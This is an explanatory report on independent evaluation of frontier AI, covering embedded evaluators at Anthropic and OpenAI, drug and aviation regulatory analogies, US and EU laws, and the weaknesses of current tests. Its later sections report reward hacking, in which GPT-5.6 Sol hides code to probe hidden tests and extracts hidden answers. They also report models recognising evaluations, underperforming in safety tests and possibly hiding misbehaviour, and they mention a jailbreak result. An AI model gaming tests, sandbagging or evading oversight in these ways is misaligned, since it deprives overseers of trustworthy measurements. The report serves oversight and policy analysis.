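Anthropic had earlier named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays directly for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its assessments, so Anthropic was trying two quite different kinds of evaluator.

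Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work, but bank examiners represent a government that can compel a bank to admit them, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

### OpenAI signs four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools for studying what happens inside a model. Their tasks and terms differ.

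Apollo's team will assess four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect it from the models' reasoning. Brundage and colleagues wanted verifiable claims of this kind in 2020.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. The agreement fixes which run METR examines, but METR decides what to look for. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs.

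The table compares the announced terms.

| Company and evaluator | People and time | What they examine | Access | Publication and redaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Six people, from October 2026 | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, in METR's own assessments | Internal tools close to those of Anthropic's risk teams; open conversation with staff, apart from the restricted categories | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly |
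| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Four agreed claims about subversion | Selected models, training data and records; staff whom OpenAI has approved | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
| OpenAI: METR | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | One training run, with METR setting the priorities; then OpenAI's monitoring | Versions of the model from that run, with records of its behaviour and monitoring | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
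| OpenAI: Transluce | A team on site for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | Interpretability researchers on site | Training runs, mainly to help OpenAI improve them | The internals of OpenAI's models, studied with Goodfire's software | Goodfire will publish some of what it learns as the work continues |

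Apollo's agreement with OpenAI has an unusual rule about conversations. If an engineer mentions over lunch that her team repeated a safety test after a bad result, Apollo can't publish this on her word alone. It can ask OpenAI for an "attestation", an official statement that the information is true, or try to establish the fact from other evidence, such as the test records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions.

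The rule has some merit, since a remark over lunch may be wrong and an official statement gives readers something to hold the company to. But it makes it harder to publish the informal knowledge that embedding is supposed to provide. Apollo may learn something important, find no record of it, and be able to publish only that OpenAI wouldn't confirm it.

### Whether OpenAI's terms amount to employee-like access

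Critics quickly compared the agreements with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help an evaluator find her blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

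If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This probably deters the employees evaluators would most like to hear from, because someone with a concern about management may not want management to know she raised it.

Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, added that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessment teams. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Intellectual property could cover a great deal at an AI company, depending on how OpenAI interprets it.

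Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently dismissed, called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. He thought embedded auditing would work only if auditors had the same access as employees, instead of coming in to do a specific job.

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz was more positive. He argued in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that people should welcome the programme, because OpenAI had picked credible organisations and nobody had forced it to. But he thought the programme clearly fell short of the promise. He noted that OpenAI presented it as meeting its commitments under the Accord without mentioning what Altman had said on 12 September, and he thought Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work.

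OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. In a statement to NPR, it added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the company's announcement called the agreements a first phase and promised more embedded work in the longer term.

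The reply about a first phase is reasonable. METR went from reading Anthropic's drafts to having desks in Anthropic's offices in about a year, and OpenAI could follow the same route. OpenAI's terms are also better than Anthropic's in one respect, because all four of OpenAI's assessors can publish something after redactions, while SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

The reply that there are no standards is weaker. No industry body had set any, but by November OpenAI could read both METR's proposal and Anthropic's terms. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. It therefore knew what a fuller assessment would look like when it agreed to a smaller one, perhaps for good reasons of security or time.

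### Whether each round raises the minimum

Supporters can point to improvements in the terms METR works under. Companies that once approved some of its reports gave up that right for the industry report in the spring, and in October Anthropic accepted limits on what it could redact. But these terms don't guarantee an informative report. The published version of METR's November assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research lacked some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

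The improvement didn't carry over fully to OpenAI, whose first agreements were narrower than Anthropic's from a month earlier. That is a problem for the view, which depends on the best existing terms becoming the minimum for other companies. A developer can always say that its programme is new and start with narrower terms.

Still, critics measured OpenAI against Altman's promise and Anthropic's example, which is the kind of normative expectation that Bicchieri's test requires. OpenAI also felt the need to explain itself, which Finnemore and Sikkink would count as some evidence of a norm. The case is odd, though, because OpenAI's explanation was partly that no standard existed.

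A shortage of evaluators may hold back the practice even if companies grant more access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people can't audit a frontier developer, whereas large banks have teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicted that the METR team would spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. His firm sells security services, but METR's staffing problems support his point. METR now has to staff work at OpenAI too. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR raised about $71 million in six months of 2026, but that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers.

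The other signatories of the Accord have more room to choose the terms they offer evaluators. Google and Meta took part in METR's spring pilot, while Nvidia and xAI did not. All four have promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but only Anthropic and OpenAI promised employee-like access. If the other companies copy OpenAI's first agreements, they can claim to have met their commitments under the Accord, and evaluators who want Anthropic's terms will have to negotiate with each company separately.

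## The view that governments must set and enforce the norms, as for medicines and aircraft

METR works inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. If a rival pulled ahead or a report drove customers away, the company could end the arrangement next year, breaking only a promise, not a law. People who favour regulation conclude that the law must require developers to submit to testing, and that a public authority must decide which tests are adequate. They want both because a developer that must be tested but can choose the test will probably choose an easy one.

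Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that "we cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework." About three in four Californians said in spring 2026 that the government should require testing of advanced models, according to a Carnegie Endowment survey cited in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

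Private firms could still do most of the auditing under this view. The state would license them, set the standards they apply and punish developers that refused them access. Supporters usually point to medicines and aircraft, two dangerous products that companies can't sell in the United States until a government agency approves them.

### How American drug law moved from labels to proof

Before 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without showing that it was safe. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 dealt mainly with adulterated products and false labels. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous solvent, and sold the mixture without testing its safety. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Federal inspectors could seize the remaining bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir",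 which falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

The next year Congress passed a law requiring companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. A company could start selling the drug if the agency didn't object within a fixed review period. In 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, received an application for a sedative called thalidomide. She kept asking for better evidence, and each request restarted the review period. Meanwhile, doctors elsewhere discovered that the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies.

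The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies. They also required the FDA to approve each drug, so companies could no longer sell one just because the agency had not objected.

Thalidomide was a safety problem, but the best-known part of the 1962 law concerned efficacy. Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on drug reform since 1959, and he got the votes because of the scandal. A disaster can get a law passed quickly, but the law's contents depend heavily on what people have already drafted.

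The system has drawbacks too. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, with little evidence that the missing drugs would have been ineffective. Other researchers disputed how much of the fall the law had caused, since the fall began before 1962. But a regulator who approves a harmful drug usually attracts more blame than one who delays a useful drug, and an AI regulator would probably face the same pressure.

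### Certification, investigation and confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation safety relies on several institutions with different jobs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design of each type of aircraft, the factory's production system, and each individual plane. Manufacturers need further approval for significant changes to a design.

When a plane crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates the cause. The board is separate from the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which matters because the FAA may itself have contributed to the accident by approving a bad design. The board can't fine anyone or rewrite the rules, but it can publicly recommend changes, including to the FAA.

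Aviation's system for confidential reports was created after a crash near Washington in December 1974. A TWA crew misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had almost made the same mistake six weeks earlier and had told their employer, but the warning never reached TWA. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots didn't trust the FAA with reports of their own mistakes, so NASA, which can't punish them, collects the reports and removes the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it.

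California's expert panel on frontier AI proposed something similar in June 2025. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* describes a government system, modelled partly on aviation and healthcare, in which developers must report incidents and users can choose to.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Legal authority doesn't help much if the regulator relies on the manufacturer to do the checking. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used readings from only one.

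The FAA had certified the plane, but it had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf. The agency had done this for decades in various forms, because it didn't have enough engineers to check everything. During development Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful, and some of the FAA officials assessing the plane didn't know. Boeing also persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

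A House of Representatives committee investigated and published its report in 2020. The committee had obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. Congress then gave the FAA more control over who could act on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

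AI regulators would be more tempted to delegate, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers, and the developers own the computers on which the tests run. Licensed outside assessors would face less pressure than Boeing's employees did, since the developer couldn't promote or dismiss them. The government would still need enough experts of its own to notice when an assessor had misunderstood the product.

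### What the two models need that AI lacks

A drug trial tests one drug for one condition. Researchers compare patients who received the drug with similar patients who didn't, using an agreed endpoint such as whether they survive for five years. But people use a general-purpose AI model for purposes as different as legal advice, coding and companionship, and experts have no accepted measure of whether it is safe enough for all of them.

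The most serious AI dangers may also be too rare to measure by testing. If an evaluator makes *n* independent attempts and sees no failure, she can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that a model does something catastrophic less than once in a million uses, she would need roughly three million attempts without a failure, and these would have to resemble how people will use the model.

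Aircraft engineers deal with even smaller risks. Certification guidance generally allows a fault that could destroy a plane only if it is expected to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody flies a billion test hours, so engineers calculate the figure from the known failure rates of parts and the ways those parts can fail together. AI researchers can't do this because they don't know what the "parts" of a model's behaviour are or how they fail.

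Both industries also assume a stable product. A drug manufacturer needs permission to change a pill's ingredients significantly, whereas an AI developer can change its model without asking anyone. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug does not do.

These problems mostly affect approval before launch. Accident investigation and confidential reporting can work without an agreed endpoint or a product that stays the same. Investigators mainly need records of what happened and the authority to obtain them, so governments could probably copy these parts of the aviation system first.

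### What American states and the European Union require

The laws in force mostly require disclosure from developers and leave much of the choice of tests to them. California's SB 53 places its main duties on companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company with a vague framework has less to violate. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

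In September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on independent AI auditors. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Under AB 1405, auditors who assess whether a company's internal controls meet California law must register with the state from January 2029. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or have an interest that could reasonably impair its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company within the previous 12 months. Each report must describe the limits of the audit and any repairs, and the auditor must keep the records for at least ten years. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration, and the state can refer them for prosecution or other enforcement.

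AB 1405 covers audits of controls needed for legal compliance, so it may not apply to an evaluator who only measures what a model can do. METR's work on misalignment could fall outside the law for this reason, depending on how the state interprets the law's definition of an audit.

The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organisation. To qualify, an organisation must show the state that it can assess AI risks and choose sound methods. It then reports every year on its methods and on any funding that affects its independence. Developers have one legal reason to hire such an organisation. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, though nobody yet knows how much weight courts will give it.

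New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union comes closer to requiring outside evaluation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large-scale misuse or loss of control. Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Those that refuse to sign it, as Meta did, must satisfy the Act by other means.

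Developers that sign the code's safety chapter promise to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. A developer can skip the independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed in the required way, or if it searched early and couldn't find anyone suitable. The second exception could matter a great deal while evaluators are so scarce. After launch, developers must also give some independent evaluators free access and not retaliate against those who follow the rules. This is close to the safe harbor that American researchers have requested.

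Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its AI Office can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. METR and Apollo have no power to compel developers.

The table compares these laws with two proposals, which the next two parts describe.

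| Law or proposal | Who is covered | Who assesses | Against what | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Mainly the developer | Its own published framework and the duties to disclose | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors; developers may choose an audit | Registered auditors or designated verification organisations | State law and recognised methods | Auditors can lose their registration or designation |
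| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Mainly the developer, under a state office | Its own published framework and the duties to disclose | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | Developers of models with systemic risk | The developer and, under the code, outside evaluators; the AI Office can add its own | The Act, with the code as one way to comply | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million |
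| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on size | Licensed verification organisations | Adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk | Verifiers can lose their licences |
| California's November report | Major frontier developers | Licensed verification organisations | Baseline standards set by the state | Emergency shutdown; verifiers can lose their licences |

### California's November report

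Soon after signing the two auditor laws, Newsom ordered state agencies to consult outside experts and recommend stronger laws by 16 November. The order followed incidents including the attack on Hugging Face. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the agencies were asked to consider whether the state should station auditors inside frontier developers, have outsiders verify the developers' safety documents and require an emergency "kill switch". The order also brought forward some deadlines, so the state now has to publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 2027 and start registering auditors by December.

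Newsom released the report on 18 November. The four experts were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a plan for licensed verification organisations to turn the state's standards into test procedures, assess models continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. This would remove a serious weakness of the embedded assessments, in which a developer can keep part of the evidence from everyone except the evaluator. The public might still see no more than it does now.

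Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that the state could revoke the licence of an organisation that lost its independence or expertise. The report also proposes that the state consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting them choose their own. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the state could limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

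The shutdown power would apply when there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. A developer would have to obey at once but could challenge the order in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that worked and lift the order once the danger had passed. The California Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance, as UA.News reports.

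Those investigations are partly modeled on aviation's, but they would follow only a shutdown. The transportation board also studies smaller accidents, which happen more often and can reveal a fault before it kills many people. Unlike in aviation, the state would be investigating an emergency in which it had given the orders, so a body outside the government's chain of command might investigate it better.

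The recommendations need the legislature's approval. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law", Jefferson Public Radio reported. His statement didn't mention mandatory testing, which of the recommendations would do the most to establish outside evaluation. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report had advanced the discussion of independent evaluation.

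The report also covers only catastrophic risk, not discrimination or harm to children's mental health. California law defines catastrophic risk as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage through a cyberattack or an autonomous system. Its co-authors argue that a system of qualified auditors for catastrophic risk would make it easier to test for other harms later.

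### The FRONTIER Act and the international statements

The main federal proposal takes the same approach. It began in June as part of the Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft required audits twice a year for frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Auditors would have to be certified by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body.

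The draft was then split into 11 bills, and the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among the Act's requirements, which vary with the developer's size.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that has promoted this model for years, explains that under the bill the government would license competing verification organisations and hold them and the developers to one standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk. The bill doesn't prescribe particular tests, so verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress. They could lose their licences if their work proved unreliable.

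This suits a science that changes quickly, but without an agreed endpoint, the verifiers would have to decide what "adequate" means while competing for customers. The power to revoke licences would help most if the government could spot a lenient verifier before a disaster. Fathom itself wants the bill to give the government more ways to make companies close gaps early.

The bill's June draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating how developers build models, though not how people use them. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (SB 315). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that the FRONTIER Act was still in committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. If Congress replaces the state laws with a weakly enforced federal one, supporters of regulation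 could end up with less than they have now.

Other governments have so far relied on joint statements. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which has 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada and Singapore. The signatories ask companies for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks. They also ask United Nations members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification.

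Support later grew to nearly 30 countries, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The statement isn't binding and sets no technical thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The statement uses the word "mandatory", which is odd because no authority can enforce its request.

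Britain and France signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November, along with seven other governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta and xAI are not on the list. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits the signatories to comply strictly with standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation.

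The declaration's paragraph on developers is more cautious. Developers will support evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, which a company could read as permission to carry on as before. The declaration still goes further than the voluntary White House Accord in one respect, because companies that signed the declaration accept in principle that public authorities should set the standard.

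### What state evaluators can do

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI have some advantages that a nonprofit can't easily obtain.

One advantage governments have is access to secret information. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, an evaluator needs questions whose correct answers are often classified. Government scientists can write those questions and judge the answers, while a private evaluator may have to use substitutes based on public information. In cybersecurity, officials may know from intelligence work which methods hostile states are using and can test whether a model makes those methods easier to carry out.

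Governments can also warn one another, or a power company, about a weakness that would be dangerous to publish. They don't depend on fees from developers. Like private groups, they can test models whose makers never asked for it, but a government's findings may also affect what its agencies are allowed to buy. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models CAISI tested.

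That evaluation also shows the drawback. The US commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, presented the results as proof that American AI was ahead. The measurements may be sound, but a government that wants its companies to win has an interest in the outcome, so other countries might want their own evaluators to repeat the comparison.

Both bodies have expertise but lack regulatory authority, and neither can force a developer to hand over an unreleased model. The EU's AI Office has regulatory authority but has been testing frontier models for less time. Advocates of public enforcement would like one institution to have both the authority and the expertise.

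### The objection that laws produce minimal compliance

Matt O'Shaughnessy, of the digital rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they have an assessment only because the law requires it. He told Jefferson Public Radio that assessors then find it harder to persuade people in the company to make deeper changes. A developer that invites an evaluator presumably wants to learn something, whereas one that a regulator forces to accept an evaluator may answer only the questions it is asked.

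The best-known evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023. It covers employers that use automated tools to help choose whom to hire or promote. An independent auditor must check each tool for bias no more than a year before it is used. The auditor mainly calculates an "impact ratio", the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool recommends 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants, but the law sets no minimum ratio. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

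For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with nothing on its website might use no such tool, have decided that the law didn't cover it, or be ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, so the researchers called the absence of documents "null compliance".

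The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The city relied mostly on complaints, but applicants rarely know that software has rejected them.

Supporters of regulation can fairly reply that the law was badly designed. It let companies decide whether it applied to them, set no passing mark and gave officials little reason to check. Bauer-Kahan argues that strong legal requirements prevent tests done for show. The approach in California's November report would avoid several of New York City's mistakes, because the state would set the standards and read the full findings. Research on inspections of financial auditors also suggests that public oversight can improve private checking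 when inspections take place.

The reply doesn't fully answer O'Shaughnessy. New York City's employers did little because they expected no consequences, but he also worries about companies that do the minimum under a law with real penalties. Such a company might keep fewer written records of its doubts or route every conversation with an auditor through its lawyers, and stronger enforcement could make this worse.

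Aviation partly solves this problem by having the FAA punish violations while NASA collects reports from people who admit mistakes. Governments could do the same for AI, with one agency enforcing the tests and another, with no power to fine anyone, taking confidential reports of mistakes and near misses. California's plan to give regulators the auditors' unredacted findings would help the state catch dishonest companies, but employees may be less willing to tell an auditor about a mistake if they know the regulator will read about it.

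## The view that evaluations cannot yet support a norm, and the work on shared methods

Some researchers think most current tests of AI models are too poor to support a norm. A law can make a developer test its model, and an auditor can confirm that it did, but neither helps much if the test is poor. These researchers would first improve the methods and get evaluators to share them, as happened with car crash tests, which were crude in the 1970s and improved over several decades.

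### The sceptical argument

Different researchers have made different parts of this argument. Put together, it goes like this:

- **Premise 1.** A norm of testing protects people only if the tests predict how models behave in use.
- **Premise 2.** Present tests often don't.
- **Conclusion.** A norm built on present tests can reassure people falsely.

In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) support the first premise, arguing that evaluation made other products safer because it tracked real risks. Some of them work for Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, so the criticism comes partly from within the industry.

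The premise is slightly too strong. A test that uncovers a fault can protect people even if it gives little indication of how often the fault will appear in use. The premise is more convincing when tests find no faults, because a developer that launches a model on that basis is relying on the tests to predict what will happen after launch.

Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, supports the second premise. He told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are of much use outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said people still can't evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. She thinks results get less accurate as evaluators move from a single model to a complete system, and then to several agents working together.

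One reason is that most tests leave out the people who use the model. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count from the end of 2023 in which fewer than 6 per cent of generative AI evaluations covered how people interact with the system. For example, a model may do well on medical exam questions that list every relevant symptom. A worried patient may leave out the important one, and the exam score doesn't measure whether the model would ask about it.

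Researchers describe such problems with terms from the study of measurement. A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure, and external validity if its results hold outside the test. It is reproducible if another team can repeat it and get the same result. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences to examine how benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) deal with construct validity. It warns that a high score on a test with low construct validity may be irrelevant or misleading.

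The same review supports the conclusion, describing how weak benchmarks can lead to policies without solid evidence. Weidinger and colleagues add that people may assume widely used AI systems have been evaluated as thoroughly as they expect other products to be. If the norm only requires developers to publish test results, a developer can meet it with an uninformative test and still look responsible.

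Most of these critics see some value in tests but question how far to rely on the results. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of very long-term goals. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, who also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, told NPR that evaluations are among the best evidence the industry has about safety.

### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

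One example is METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR tried to estimate the model's "time horizon", which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To do this, METR gives a model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

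METR caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

METR could score these attempts in three ways, and the choice changed the estimate enormously.

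| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left the attempt out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

A simpler, invented case shows why. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 3 out of 10, or 30 per cent. If the evaluator leaves out the five cheating attempts, it is 3 out of 5, or 60 per cent. If cheating counts as success, it is 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent. The first rule suggests a time horizon below 20 hours, and the other two suggest one above it.

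None of the rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may underestimate the model, since it might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding the shortcut can take skill. Leaving the attempts out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

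METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The highest was far outside the range METR's tasks can measure reliably, and the other two depended on METR's ability to detect cheating. Any cheating it missed would have counted as a legitimate success, even under the usual rule. METR also thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so another team might have seen a different rate of cheating.

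METR still concluded that Sol was unlikely to enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on scores OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own headline measurement contributed little to it.

A result like this would be hard to use in a rule. If developers agreed to add safeguards to any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, Sol would need them under two scoring methods but not under METR's usual one. Developers would have to agree on how to score cheating before agreeing on the threshold.

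### Faulty questions and models that recognise tests

Sometimes the test itself contains errors. MMLU, a set of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, was for years one of the tests whose scores developers quoted most. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues checked a large sample by hand and estimated that about 6.5 per cent of the questions contained errors. Some had the wrong answer marked as correct, and others were unclear or had more than one correct answer. In virology, 57 per cent of the questions they checked had errors.

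Faults like these matter most when models do well. If the best models all score around 90 per cent, bad questions making up a few per cent of the test can reverse their ranking. A model that scored 100 per cent would probably have memorised the answers. This can happen through what evaluators call contamination, when developers train a model on web pages that include the test.

Models can also recognise when they are being tested. METR saw Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. The 2026 International AI Safety Report cited evidence that some models had begun to underperform in safety tests, according to the newsletter *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

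A clean evaluation result can be hard to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI detected and reported the misbehaviour. If future models show much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because they may have learned to avoid detection. METR says evaluators can't tell from a traditional pre-launch test whether a model is safer or just better at hiding misbehaviour. To find out, they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which is one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators.

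### What a science of evaluation would require

Weidinger and colleagues accept most of the criticism but don't want to give up on testing. They want AI evaluation to become a science, with theories that tests can contradict, instruments that give consistent results, and measures that researchers keep improving. They contrast this with the current habit of building benchmarks that may be obsolete within months. They make three demands and draw lessons for each from other fields.

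**Tests should track performance in the real world.** Drug companies test medicines before selling them, but some side effects appear only after many people have taken the drug, so doctors and manufacturers also report problems afterwards. Reports to an American vaccine database helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines occasionally caused heart inflammation. Health officials then issued a warning and new dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected.

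An AI developer could use reports in a similar way. If monitoring shows that a model writes working code that users often misunderstand, evaluators could test whether people can follow the code later models write, as well as whether it runs.

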